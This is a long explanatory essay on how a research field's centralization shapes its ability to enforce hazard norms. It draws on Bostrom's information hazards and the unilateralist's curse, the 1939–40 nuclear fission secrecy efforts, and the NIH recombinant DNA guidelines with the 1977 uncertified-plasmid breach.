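# How a research community's degree of centralization shapes its ability to enforce hazard norms

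## What a hazard norm is and how centralization is measured

A hazard norm is a research field's shared rule about which dangerous work its members should avoid, delay, withhold or share only with some people. Such rules exist because some findings, such as a weapon design or a way to break a widely used cipher, can help people do great harm. A few of these norms have the force of law, others rest on a statement that journals or researchers have signed, and many are unwritten. Scientists ordinarily publish what they find, and their careers depend on it, so a researcher who follows a hazard norm acts against both custom and self-interest.

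Fields also differ in their centralization, the degree to which a few actors control the money, materials, jobs, publication venues or legal permission that researchers need. In some fields one agency funds most of the work and a few laboratories own the equipment, while in others anyone with a laptop can produce a result and post it the same day. One would expect hazard norms to hold better where someone can withhold what researchers need. Physics, biology, cryptography, software security and AI have all had cases that test this expectation.

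### Information hazards

The underlying danger is usually called an information hazard, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The term excludes falsehoods, even harmful ones.

Several of Bostrom's subtypes matter for designing a norm because each calls for withholding something different. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, so an editor can publish the paper without the sequence. An idea hazard comes from the general idea, and cutting the details achieves little because a capable developer may only need to learn that something is possible. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a potent possibility that is already public, because any hint shortens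 an adversary's long search through ways of doing harm.

Attention hazards make enforcement awkward because punishing a violator in public causes some of the harm that the norm was meant to prevent. Bostrom's example of an attention hazard is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after the Thatcher government tried to ban it. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) warn that a loud public quarrel over whether a paper should have appeared publicizes the paper, shows bad actors which approaches experts fear most, and rewards people who want notoriety.

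None of this is a general case for secrecy. Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is in many cases to do nothing, and he warns that restrictions on information have often served special interests. He also describes a "norm hazard" (distinct from a hazard norm), the risk that convenient exceptions will erode fragile habits of truth-seeking and honest reporting. Every hazard norm carries some of that risk because it is such an exception.

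### Withholding, agreeing and punishing

A field enforces a hazard norm only when it punishes members who publish results it has agreed they should withhold. People often confuse enforcement with the agreement itself, or with a researcher's decision to withhold a result. Evidence that researchers withheld a result doesn't show that anyone could have made them withhold it.

In 2013 a team reported what looked like a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralize. Lewis and colleagues recount that the team asked to publish without depositing the toxin's genetic sequence in a public database, and that the journal agreed because no antitoxin existed. Because the discoverers censored themselves, the case doesn't show what a rival team with the same toxin would have done. Withholding the sequence also meant that fewer groups could work on a countermeasure or check the claim.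 When other laboratories eventually received strains of the organism, their tests contradicted the original findings on both the sequence and the antitoxins.

A hazard norm can also rest on voluntary agreement. In the early 2000s, after two studies that some people thought could aid bioweapons development, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen submissions for material especially prone to misuse and to seek outside advice on it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) points out that these procedures had no legal status. A journal that quietly dropped them would have risked, at most, the other journals' disapproval.

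The clearest example in the same science of a rule backed by a penalty is one that favours openness. Kling and McKim (2000), in *Not Just a Matter of Time*, found that many molecular biology journals required authors to submit gene sequences and similar data to a shared database before publication, and would not print the paper if they refused. The botulinum team was asking for an exemption from this kind of expectation. Lewis and colleagues note that funders increasingly require grantees to make their data public, and that universities seldom grant tenure for unpublished papers. Funders also have policies that encourage recipients to consider misuse, but few procedures or tools for carrying them out. Biology has long had working ways to enforce norms, and most of them encourage publication.

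### The parts of centralization

Whether a field can use those mechanisms to enforce restraint depends on who controls what. Centralization has at least five parts, and a field can be centralized in one and decentralized in another.

| Part | Who can refuse | What they can deny, and to whom | Who escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Public agencies, foundations, companies | Money, to researchers who cannot pay for the work themselves | People with another sponsor; anyone whose work is cheap or already finished |
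| Materials and equipment | Owners of instruments, samples and computing power; suppliers | Access, to researchers without their own | Theorists; anyone with substitutes |
| Employment | Universities, institutes, companies | A post, a promotion or clearance to publish, to their own staff | Independent researchers; staff willing to leave |
| Publication venues | Journals, conferences, preprint servers | An audience and a mark of quality, to authors who want credit | Anyone content to post a result elsewhere |
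| Legal authority | Governments, courts | Permission to do, export or publish the work, to everyone under their jurisdiction | People in other countries; people who can stay anonymous |

A rough measure for each part is the number of suppliers who would all have to refuse before a researcher could not proceed. A sole funder can stop a project by refusing it, but if there are ten funders, one refusal only delays it. If the number is very small and researchers cannot easily do without the resource, the field has a choke point. The timing of a refusal also matters, because funders and equipment owners can refuse before a dangerous result exists, whereas an editor refuses after the author has it and can describe it at a conference.

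A field can be centralized in its equipment but not in how it shares results, as high-energy physics was in the mid-1990s. Kling and McKim report that physicists then had only six colliding-beam detectors in the world, and that single experiments drew more than 400 members from over 30 institutions. Few sciences have had such centralized control of equipment. Yet since the 1970s physicists had been sending unrefereed papers to clearinghouses that passed them on to interested colleagues, and most later posted drafts to an electronic server on the day they submitted them to a journal. The people who ran an accelerator could stop an experiment, but no journal editor could have kept its result from the field. Molecular biologists at the time shared drafts only within small circles and reached everyone else through journals, so their editors could keep a result from spreading widely.

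A single scale of centralization would mislead even if strong outside control of one type over research organizations usually comes with strong control of the others, because the channels through which results travel follow each field's habits. *Institutional environments and breakthroughs in science*, a comparison of France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, sets out Hollingsworth's theory that these controls do go together because they reinforce one another. The comparison, however, deals with organizations' freedom to appoint staff or open new lines of research.

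A formal power to refuse also does not always give much control. Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez (2018), in *Autonomy and Authority in Public Research Organisations*, borrow a distinction from economics between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority depends on who has the information. A funder may have the right to halt a hazardous experiment but still rely on the applicant to reveal the hazard. Employers also differ in how much real authority they have. In what Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez call autonomous organizations, such as universities, the professional staff largely set and enforce their own standards. Firms doing applied research usually supervise the work itself. A count of employers will therefore overstate the control that universities have and understate the control that companies have.

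All five parts involve reputation. The sociologist Richard Whitley described sciences as reputational work organizations, in which researchers work for a reputation among their colleagues, and this gives those colleagues control over the work. According to Jappe, Pithan and Heinze (2018), in *Does bibliometric research confer legitimacy to research assessment practice?*, control is strong when a field governs both the training in its standard skills and the technical language in which results must be reported, because it then controls how researchers earn a reputation. Control is limited when outsiders help judge the work, when techniques are not standardized, or when a reputation in the field has little value. One sign of strong control is that outsiders find it hard to contribute.

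Jappe and colleagues measured centralization in research on citation metrics. They collected 169 new metrics proposed since 1972, mapped which organizations cited which up to 2016, and checked whether new metrics came from the core of the network or its edge. The edge produced as many influential metrics as the core. Newcomers remained a large share of contributors throughout, and the best-known metric of recent decades, the h-index, came from an outsider. With so little control over reputations, the specialists could not get others to follow their methodological advice, and commercial database companies set the standards in practice. Nobody's safety was at stake in that field, so it offers an analogy for hazard norms rather than a test of them. But the same mechanism should apply, because colleagues' disapproval is a weak sanction against a newcomer whose reputation and next job depend on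 people outside the field.

### What enforcement requires

To enforce a hazard norm, a field needs an agreed definition of a violation, a way to detect one, a sanction that matters to violators, and someone willing to impose it.

Hazardous research is hard to define. Lewis and colleagues argue that no clear line separates hazardous biology from harmless biology. The United States policy they describe covered work only if it both matched one of seven types of experiment and used an organism on a set list, and they note that it is easy to imagine dangerous work that meets neither condition. A precise list makes violations easy to prove but leaves gaps. Closing those gaps with a broad standard lets the accused reasonably argue that they broke no rule.

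Detecting a violation is usually easy, because researchers who publish for credit sign their papers. It is much harder when people share results privately, post anonymously or never write the work up. Even perfect detection comes after the information is out, and punishing the author cannot recall it, whereas unpaid tax can often still be collected. Punishment can only influence the next person.

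Whether a sanction hurts depends on what the researcher still needs from the people imposing it, which the parts of centralization help determine. Those people must also be willing to impose it, even when doing so harms them. A journal that rejects a striking paper loses it to a competitor, and a university that dismisses a prominent scientist also loses the scientist's grants. The whole field benefits from the norm, but the punisher alone bears the loss from enforcing it, a problem that economists have studied in experiments on group punishment.

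A simple condition ties these requirements together. A researcher who weighs only costs and benefits complies when

*d* × *S* > *G*

where *d* is the chance of detection, *S* the cost of the sanction and *G* the gain from publishing rather than keeping quiet. Suppose a publication is worth one year's salary to its author. If detection is certain, any sanction that costs more than a year's salary will do. If the chance is one in ten, the sanction has to cost more than ten years' salary, which few research bodies could impose. The condition also assumes that punishment follows whenever someone detects a violation. If the responsible body acts only half the time, the necessary sanction doubles.

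Researchers usually gain a lot by publishing. According to *Funding mechanisms as incentive systems*, hiring, promotion and grant renewal reward publications over replication and speed over collaboration, and researchers respond rationally. Publication also establishes who found something first. *Exploring Collaborative Debating Models for the future of science* (2026) describes how claims to priority and reputation rest on that public record, and how reputation helps scientists obtain further resources. If a researcher withholds a result, a rival may publish it a year later, and the researcher then loses the credit without having kept the result secret. A powerful funder or employer can also weaken the incentive to publish by giving career credit for work that stays unpublished.

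Not everyone calculates like this. *Reflexive Behaviour* (2021), a study of publication pressure in astronomy, draws on earlier research suggesting that people who see decisions and resource distribution as fair are more likely to follow norms. That research concerned scientific misconduct, but there is no obvious reason why hazard norms would be exempt. It suggests that a body which imposes rules high-handedly may have to detect and punish more to get the same compliance. The condition also fits poorly when a researcher publishes because they believe the world is better off knowing, since career penalties may hardly matter to them.

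### The unilateralist's curse

Acting on conviction can cause trouble even when everyone means well. Bostrom and colleagues consider a group in which any member can take some step alone, such as releasing a result. Each member wants to take the step only if it serves the common good, but their estimates of its value contain honest errors. If the step is in fact harmful, the person who most underestimates the harm is the most likely to act, and it takes only one person to act. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, starts from the same comparison, pointing out that everyone else at the auction thought the price was too high.

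Let *p* be the chance that any one actor wrongly judges a harmful release to be beneficial, and *n* the number of actors who could make it. Each holds back with probability 1 − *p*. If their errors are independent, all of them hold back with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one releases is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 5%, a single actor wrongly releases 5% of the time. With five actors, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. With 100 actors, that chance is above 99%.

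*p* depends on how bad the release would be. Bostrom and colleagues model errors in judging a release's value as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, a lone actor errs about 16% of the time, and with four actors the chance of release is roughly half. If the true value is −3, even 100 actors produce a release only about 13% of the time. Actors are therefore fairly unlikely to release an obviously catastrophic result by honest mistake, and the unilateralist's curse is worst for results whose harm is real but arguable.

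In these terms, a choke point works by reducing *n*, the number of actors who can each decide to go ahead. Bostrom and colleagues show that letting only the tallest member of the group decide would remove the unilateralist's curse, even if that person had no special wisdom, because one person's errors are as likely to favour caution as action. They do not recommend this rule, because nothing would protect the group from that person's mistakes. Deferring to national law has a different weakness, because it moves the problem from individuals to countries, and the most permissive country decides for all.

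The chance of release depends heavily on whether the actors' errors are independent. Researchers in one field read the same papers and share teachers, so their mistakes tend to coincide. If all 100 actors always judged alike, the chance of release would fall to 5%, the same as for a single actor. If they judged alike half the time and independently the other half, it would be about 52%. Correlation weakens the curse, but it also makes consultation less useful, because colleagues who make the same mistake will confirm it for one another.

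Actors can also correct for the curse individually by demanding stronger evidence before they act. In a version of the model where true values and errors both follow the standard bell curve, two actors do best by proceeding only when the estimated benefit exceeds 0.54, and four actors only when it exceeds 1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an online reply, mainly argues that people who allow for their own fallibility largely escape the curse. Bostrom and colleagues agree that this is true of ideally rational agents but doubt that humans can do the calculation, which typically requires estimating how many others are in the same position. A hazard norm is a cruder substitute that doesn't require the calculation. Bostrom and colleagues' slogan for this kind of deference is "comply in action, defy in thought".

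A more basic objection is that acting alone has often turned out well. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* supports this objection by citing Bostrom and colleagues, who concede that it is not at all clear that universal conformity would have improved history. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. They answer that people may remember the successes of mavericks better than the failures, and that scholars in earlier centuries were perhaps so deferential that they benefited from a push towards unilateral action. The historical objection is strong against a general duty to conform, but weaker against a norm that covers a few kinds of results that nobody can take back.

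The same arithmetic applies in reverse when any one member of a group can block something. Bostrom and colleagues cite the United Nations Security Council, where a single permanent member can veto a resolution. If five reviewers must all approve a paper, and each wrongly rejects useful work 5% of the time, they will stop about 23% of the useful papers they see. A field that centralizes by giving funder, employer, journal and government separate vetoes guards well against dangerous releases but loses much valuable research. Five reviewers who decided by majority vote would err only about once in 900 cases in either direction, if their mistakes were independent.

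## Nuclear fission: a secrecy norm that failed in 1939 and held in 1940

Nuclear physicists tried twice to keep results about uranium fission out of print. In the spring of 1939, an agreement among physicists in several countries collapsed within weeks. In June 1940, a committee of American scientists began vetting papers for journals, and the most sensitive ones stayed unpublished until after the war. Because the field, the hazard and many of the people were the same both times, comparing the two attempts is close to an experiment on how a community's structure affects its ability to enforce a hazard norm, although the start of the Second World War between them could also have affected the outcome.

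News that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them reached the United States in January 1939. Physicists then wanted to know whether each split released more neutrons. If it released enough, those neutrons would split further nuclei in a chain reaction, which might drive a power station or a bomb.

### Szilard's campaign

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist without a post, began worrying about chain reactions in 1933. According to the historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard proposed to an Oxford professor in 1935 that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. The leading British physicists found secrecy alien to science. They also thought, correctly, that the reaction he had in mind would not work.

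In January 1939 Szilard tried again with Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. In his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalls that Fermi first responded "Nuts!" Fermi thought a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10% was not remote if they might die of it. By Szilard's account, both he and Fermi wanted to be conservative, which to Fermi meant playing down the possibility and to Szilard meant preparing for it.

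On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose group was likely to look for the same neutrons. He asked for very little, saying only that American physicists were discussing whether to withhold results and that he would cable if they decided anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning his work on fission but not secrecy. No cable came, and in mid-March the French group reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

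The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. They had sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, and Szilard and Edward Teller wanted the journal to hold them. Fermi disagreed but accepted that he was in the minority. Once he learned of the French paper, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the key figure, the number of neutrons per fission. He argued that if the Americans stayed silent, Joliot would have to agree to withhold his results too, because otherwise the Americans would see his work without sharing their own. They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department.

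While Pegram deliberated, Szilard's friends recruited support for the plan. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf cabled a proposal to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had found what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

Most of the people Szilard's group approached agreed. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and the group expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. A rival group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to withhold future papers. Niels Bohr doubted both that fission could produce a devastating explosion and that anyone could keep such a secret, but he went along. John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, who saw nearly every important physics paper in the United States, also agreed.

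### The refusal from Paris

Joliot's group replied in early April that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had already reported the Carnegie group's work in February. Szilard immediately corrected the misunderstanding, explaining that the Carnegie physicists had seen a different, harmless kind of neutron. Joliot replied the same day, saying he would still publish.

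Weart reconstructs the group's other reasons from later recollections. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy in principle. He and his colleagues found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have carried more weight. The French also thought nuclear power was much nearer than a bomb, and they might struggle to raise money for it if rivals published first. And they doubted that manuscripts circulating in four countries would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union.

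In a letter of 19 April, Joliot told Szilard that he accepted the principle of an agreement, but that it would be effective only if it covered every laboratory able to take up the question. The condition was sensible, but his own laboratory did not meet it. Only the Paris and Columbia groups were doing this kind of experiment at the time, although both believed that physicists everywhere were working on it. An agreement can evidently fail even with very few actors if refusing has no serious consequences. Any breach was certain to be detected, but the gain from publishing was large, and Szilard could threaten Joliot with nothing worse than the loss of some manuscripts.

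Joliot's refusal doesn't fit the unilateralist's curse perfectly, because he did not underrate the danger any more than Fermi or Bohr did. They also thought a bomb unlikely but, unlike him, deferred to colleagues who were more worried.

The agreement then broke down at Columbia. Pegram decided that secrecy was hopeless, and the Americans asked the *Physical Review* to print their papers. The French refusal was a major reason, but Szilard later learned of another. Rabi had discovered that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist in Illinois, already knew the Columbia results, and concluded that they had leaked. In fact, Szilard had told Goldhaber under a promise of secrecy. Rabi did not know that Goldhaber was part of the agreement, because nobody at Columbia had a list of its members.

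On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, and the Columbia group's estimate of about two had made a chain reaction look barely possible. The French paper convinced many physicists that chain reactions were a real prospect. One of them warned the British government, and others wrote to two German ministries. According to the National Academies' *The Academy in World War II*, physicists had published almost a hundred articles on fission by early October.

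### A year of persuasion

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, while physicists in neutral America carried on. Szilard hoped that the new federal committee on uranium would impose some secrecy, and he suggested paying young physicists who held back papers, since withholding a paper was a real sacrifice for someone who had not yet made a name, but the committee did nothing. At its meeting in April 1940, an admiral proposed that the scientists censor themselves.

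Szilard had already started withholding his own work. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* a paper arguing that a reactor made of uranium and carbon would probably run, and asked the editor not to print it. The dated receipt from Tate (1940) put his priority on record. He also used the paper as leverage, proposing to publish it unless the government asked him not to and took some action.

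That spring Fermi measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, a property that determined whether such a reactor could work. When Szilard suggested keeping the value private, Fermi lost his temper. But Pegram, who had released the Columbia results a year earlier, also asked him to withhold it, and Fermi did. His silence may have mattered a great deal, because German physicists who measured carbon later in 1940 wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to a much scarcer material and never obtained enough of it. It is a reasonable guess that a published American value would have corrected them.

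Persuading authors one at a time worked only if they recognized that their results were dangerous. In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new element, later named plutonium, which might itself undergo fission. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. But on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had produced element 93, the first step in the sequence Turner had predicted.

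McMillan and Abelson were studying new elements and did not connect their work with the fission problem, so they had not defied anyone. The journal published their paper even though its editor had joined the 1939 scheme and had received Turner's request for delay. Physicists from as far away as Britain protested.

### Breit's committee

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was by then setting up a more systematic check. He had talked at length with Szilard and had recently joined a division of the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences. There he proposed a committee to control publication. The Council set one up under the mathematician Luther Eisenhart, and Breit ran its subcommittee on uranium. The official history of the bomb project, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), dates his proposal to April 1940, while Weart puts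 it around the beginning of June. Combining their accounts, the procedure ran as follows:

1. An author submitted a paper to a journal in the normal way, which gave it a date.
2. If the editor doubted that it was safe to print, he sent a copy to Breit, directly or through Eisenhart.
3. Breit usually posted it to the whole subcommittee, whose other members were Pegram, Harold Urey, Eugene Wigner, Jesse Beams and Lyman Briggs.
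4. The members commented, and Breit told the editor whether to publish.
5. The journal printed harmless papers. Sensitive ones went only to a limited number of researchers, and Breit said he expected to publish them eventually with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

The arrangement was informal. In *Gregory Breit* (1975), an American Institute of Physics interview, Breit recalled naming his subcommittee after isotopes to avoid mentioning uranium, and consulting people who had no official clearance. Some colleagues were prejudiced against Szilard, so Breit left him off his list. Even so, 237 journals were cooperating within a year, by the National Academies' count.

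The main difference from 1939 was that authors no longer decided alone whether to publish. An editor could refer a paper even if its author saw no problem, and the reviewers knew the whole subject well enough to notice how one result affected another. This partly closed the gap that the element 93 letter had exposed, but an editor still had to suspect a paper before referring it.

The committee soon faced a more serious case, the discovery of plutonium, which Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues reported in two letters submitted in January and March 1941. McMillan had published the discovery of element 93 in June 1940, but the first plutonium letter, which he co-authored, stayed out of print for five years.

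*How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (APS News, 2024) describes the exchange of letters that preceded the withheld papers' publication. In March 1946 Tate listed 18 letters and articles, whose authors all favoured publishing when he consulted them. He asked Richard Tolman, who had just stepped down as chairman of the Manhattan Project's declassification committee, for advice. Tolman replied that authors and the editor had no legal obligation to consult anyone, but he thought it prudent, partly because of the Espionage Act. Many of the papers, including the two on plutonium, came out that April. Seaborg and McMillan shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work, so the delay did not deprive them of credit.

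### Why the second attempt held

The small number of American journals does not by itself explain why the norm held in 1940, because control over them became useful once most journals elsewhere had closed to fission research. American physics was just as concentrated in 1939, and Tate had already agreed to help, but the scheme failed because a laboratory abroad could publish in a journal abroad. By June 1940 the war had stopped the British, French and German laboratories from publishing, and American journals were the main outlet left outside the Soviet Union.

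The offer to preserve priority was not new either. Weisskopf's cable had included it, and the French declined because they did not trust the other laboratories to wait and because an unpublished manuscript, even with a recorded date, would not have helped them raise money. Breit's offer was more believable because it came from a national body and also applied to an author's American competitors. Preserving the date lowers *G*, the gain from publishing now, in the earlier condition for compliance. This probably made consent easier for people already inclined to give it, but the evidence of 1939 indicates that it could not win over an unwilling group.

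The war was probably the main reason the norm held in 1940. Ernest Lawrence, who directed the Berkeley laboratory, wrote to Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier, but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis". Breit's letters reached editors as the German army was defeating France, so we can't know how well the same committee would have done in the spring of 1939. But alarm alone was not enough. The element 93 letter appeared in the same weeks, and its authors had no reason to think that it concerned the war. Physicists had become willing to hold papers back, and the committee gave them a way to find out which papers to withhold.

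State secrecy explains much of what came later. Smyth reports that the committee soon had almost nothing to review, because most American physicists had gone into war work. From then on the government paid for the research and controlled its reports. The voluntary system's record therefore covers perhaps a year and a half, from June 1940 to about the time the United States entered the war. That is still impressive for a body with no legal powers. But nobody seems to have defied it, so the case shows that a field complied with pre-publication review, not what the committee could have done to someone who refused.

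### Flerov's inference

The organizers of the secrecy do not seem to have foreseen that the absence of papers could alert other countries to weapons research. Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had co-discovered spontaneous fission in 1940, kept following uranium research while serving in the air force. The biographical entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich* says he noticed that foreign journals had stopped publishing articles on the subject. Scientific Russia adds that the people who used to write them had published nothing new. Flerov concluded that the work had become a secret weapons project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to start its own.

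The gap in publication was easy to see. During the war, TIME reported that American scientific journals had adopted voluntary censorship, and that the *Physical Review* had so little to print that it had gone from two issues a month to one.

Flerov's letter may not have changed much. It is unclear whether the letter alone would have made a difference, according to a 1995 review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books. Holloway explains in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that a spy had already passed a British report to Moscow in October 1941. The report concluded that a bomb was feasible. Stalin ordered a project in September 1942, after Moscow had also received intelligence about German work, and the project remained small until Hiroshima. Soviet physicists had also made their own progress before the German invasion, building on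 a paper that Rudolf Peierls had published in Britain after wondering whether he should.

Breit's committee could have made the silence less conspicuous by approving a steady supply of harmless papers, and at first it did approve some. But once the nuclear physicists had left for war work, they had few harmless papers to submit.

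## Recombinant DNA: safety rules backed by one funder

Molecular biologists in the 1970s began much as the nuclear physicists had, with a few worried people writing letters. But within two years the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the work, had made their agreement a condition of its grants. Researchers then broke the rules at least twice, so this case, unlike that of Breit's committee, shows what happened to people who broke them.

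Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. They usually insert it into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply. Some biologists feared that bacteria carrying, for example, genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. Because the danger came from doing the experiments, the norm governed laboratory work but not publication. This made violations harder to detect, since only a few colleagues might know about a forbidden experiment.

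### The voluntary pause

The earliest restraint came from a phone call, which Robert Cook-Deegan recounts in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper for a US bioethics commission. Paul Berg of Stanford had proposed putting DNA from a monkey virus into bacteria. His student Janet Mertz described the plan at a course in 1971. Robert Pollack, one of the instructors, called Berg to talk him out of it, and Berg dropped the experiment.

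By 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had shown that gene splicing in bacteria worked, so persuading one scientist to hold off was no longer enough. The National Academy of Sciences asked Berg to chair a committee on the hazards. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published an open letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on certain experiments until an international meeting could discuss them. According to Time's *Doomsday*, the pause covered work with animal tumour viruses and work that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Boyer and Cohen were among the eleven signatories, and the letter cited unpublished results from three of the signatories, so the group was asking for a pause that would also restrict its own research.

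Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as universally observed, and Cook-Deegan knows of no violation. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so a secret violation might have gone unnoticed, but anyone who wanted credit for a forbidden experiment would have had to publish it. The pause was also easier to accept than the secrecy Szilard had asked of Joliot in 1939. It covered only some experiments, the leading laboratories had already signed, and the meeting to reconsider it was seven months away.

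### From Asilomar to a condition of grants

About 150 people, 60 of them from outside the United States, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume behind barriers matched to its estimated risk, and that a few experiments should still wait. The barriers were physical, such as sealed laboratories, or biological, such as weakened bacteria that would not survive outside. NIH helped pay for the meeting, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. On the day the meeting ended, a new NIH advisory committee adopted its draft conclusions as interim rules for federally funded research.

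Detailed guidelines took another sixteen months. Donald Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, recalls that by then the Asilomar agreements "were losing their hold on the scientists". He was defending his decision as NIH director to issue the guidelines before completing an environmental review, so he had a reason to stress the urgency. Still, his account is the best available evidence of how long the voluntary norm could have lasted, and it suggests little more than a year.

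NIH issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations but, as Fredrickson emphasizes, they were not regulations, and most of their verbs were "should". Their force came from NIH's funding, which researchers who ignored them risked losing in the future. The director already had authority to set terms for the investigators NIH supported, and NIH (1976) announced that the guidelines would govern its own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors, about 25,000 of whom would receive a copy. Under NIH's current policy, *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, the penalty is still suspension or termination of the award, or a requirement to get NIH's approval in advance.

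Several people were supposed to check compliance:

- The scientist leading a project supervised its safety and had to report problems in writing.
- A biosafety committee at the university received those reports.
- NIH's advisory committee assessed new bacteria and plasmids (small rings of DNA that carry a gene into a bacterium), and the director then certified them for use.
- An NIH office interpreted the rules, approved changes to projects and kept each university's signed agreement on file.

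Fredrickson also planned to ask journal editors to have authors describe their safety precautions. Almost all of this depended on self-reporting by researchers, who had not wanted local committees to second-guess their experiments and preferred to deal with NIH. But the NIH office admitted it was "desperately understaffed".

### Work that NIH did not pay for

Companies that funded their own research had no grants to lose. Other federal research agencies soon adopted the guidelines, but in 1977 a committee of those agencies concluded that only a new law could extend the guidelines to all private work. Members of Congress introduced a dozen bills in two years. Scientists lobbied hard against the bills, evidence accumulated that the risks were small, and none of the bills became law.

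Most companies complied anyway, as the Congressional Research Service (1982) noted. Cook-Deegan argues that they did so because scientists came to see that a breach could destroy public trust and threaten the whole research effort. They had already seen Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspend recombinant DNA work within the city. The prospect of a harsher law thus helped enforce the guidelines where NIH had no direct authority. One practical obstacle was NIH's limited power to protect the trade secrets that companies would have to submit for review. When the government relaxed the guidelines in January 1979, it also asked regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration to apply them to industry under their existing powers.

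NIH's control also extends beyond its own grants. According to safety training slides from the University of Oregon, all researchers at an institution subject to the guidelines must follow them, even on projects that NIH does not fund. A university with a lot of NIH funding therefore has a strong reason to enforce the guidelines on researchers whose money comes from elsewhere.

A funder controls research only while it keeps paying for it. NIH had power over gene splicing because it was willing to fund it. For in vitro fertilization, federal rules required an ethics board to review research before the government could fund it, but after 1980 the board no longer existed. Cook-Deegan describes how the work moved to private clinics funded by fees and donations. By 1988 the congressional Office of Technology Assessment had concluded that the funding ban had removed the government's most direct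 means of influencing the research.

### The uncertified plasmid

In early 1977 several laboratories were racing to clone the rat gene for insulin. Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), used a new plasmid called pBR322. NIH's advisory committee had approved it in January, but the director had not yet certified it. Ullrich had heard about the approval by phone and apparently did not know that certification was a separate step. A colleague at UCSF made the same mistake with another gene.

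The laboratory learned on 4 February that the plasmid was not certified, but kept working with the bacteria until at least 3 March. William Rutter, who headed the department, then telephoned NIH's deputy director, DeWitt Stetten. Rutter later testified that he had handled the call "to convey the fact, but not to create a need to disclose". According to the university, Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March. The team cloned the gene again with a plasmid that NIH certified in April, and announced its success in May without mentioning the breach.

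The formal checks did not detect the breach. The chairman of the university's biosafety committee heard a rumour from a technician in May, but his committee never learned enough to recognize a violation. The head of NIH's recombinant DNA office apparently found out in September, when Nicholas Wade, a reporter for *Science*, phoned him with questions. Wade's article led to Senate hearings and to investigations by NIH and the university, which ended with "no further action".

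A patent dispute reopened the matter. In 1995 a federal judge found that the researchers had knowingly continued to use material from the uncertified plasmid, that their published data came from it, and that Rutter had not been candid with the Senate. The judge ruled the insulin patent unenforceable, partly because the rivals had obeyed the rules and might otherwise have succeeded first. For two years, breaking a safety guideline seemed to carry a very expensive penalty. Then, in *The Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company*, the appeals judge Alan Lourie (1997) reversed that part of the ruling, holding that compliance with NIH's guidelines would not have mattered to a reasonable patent examiner. The patent claims at issue failed on other grounds.

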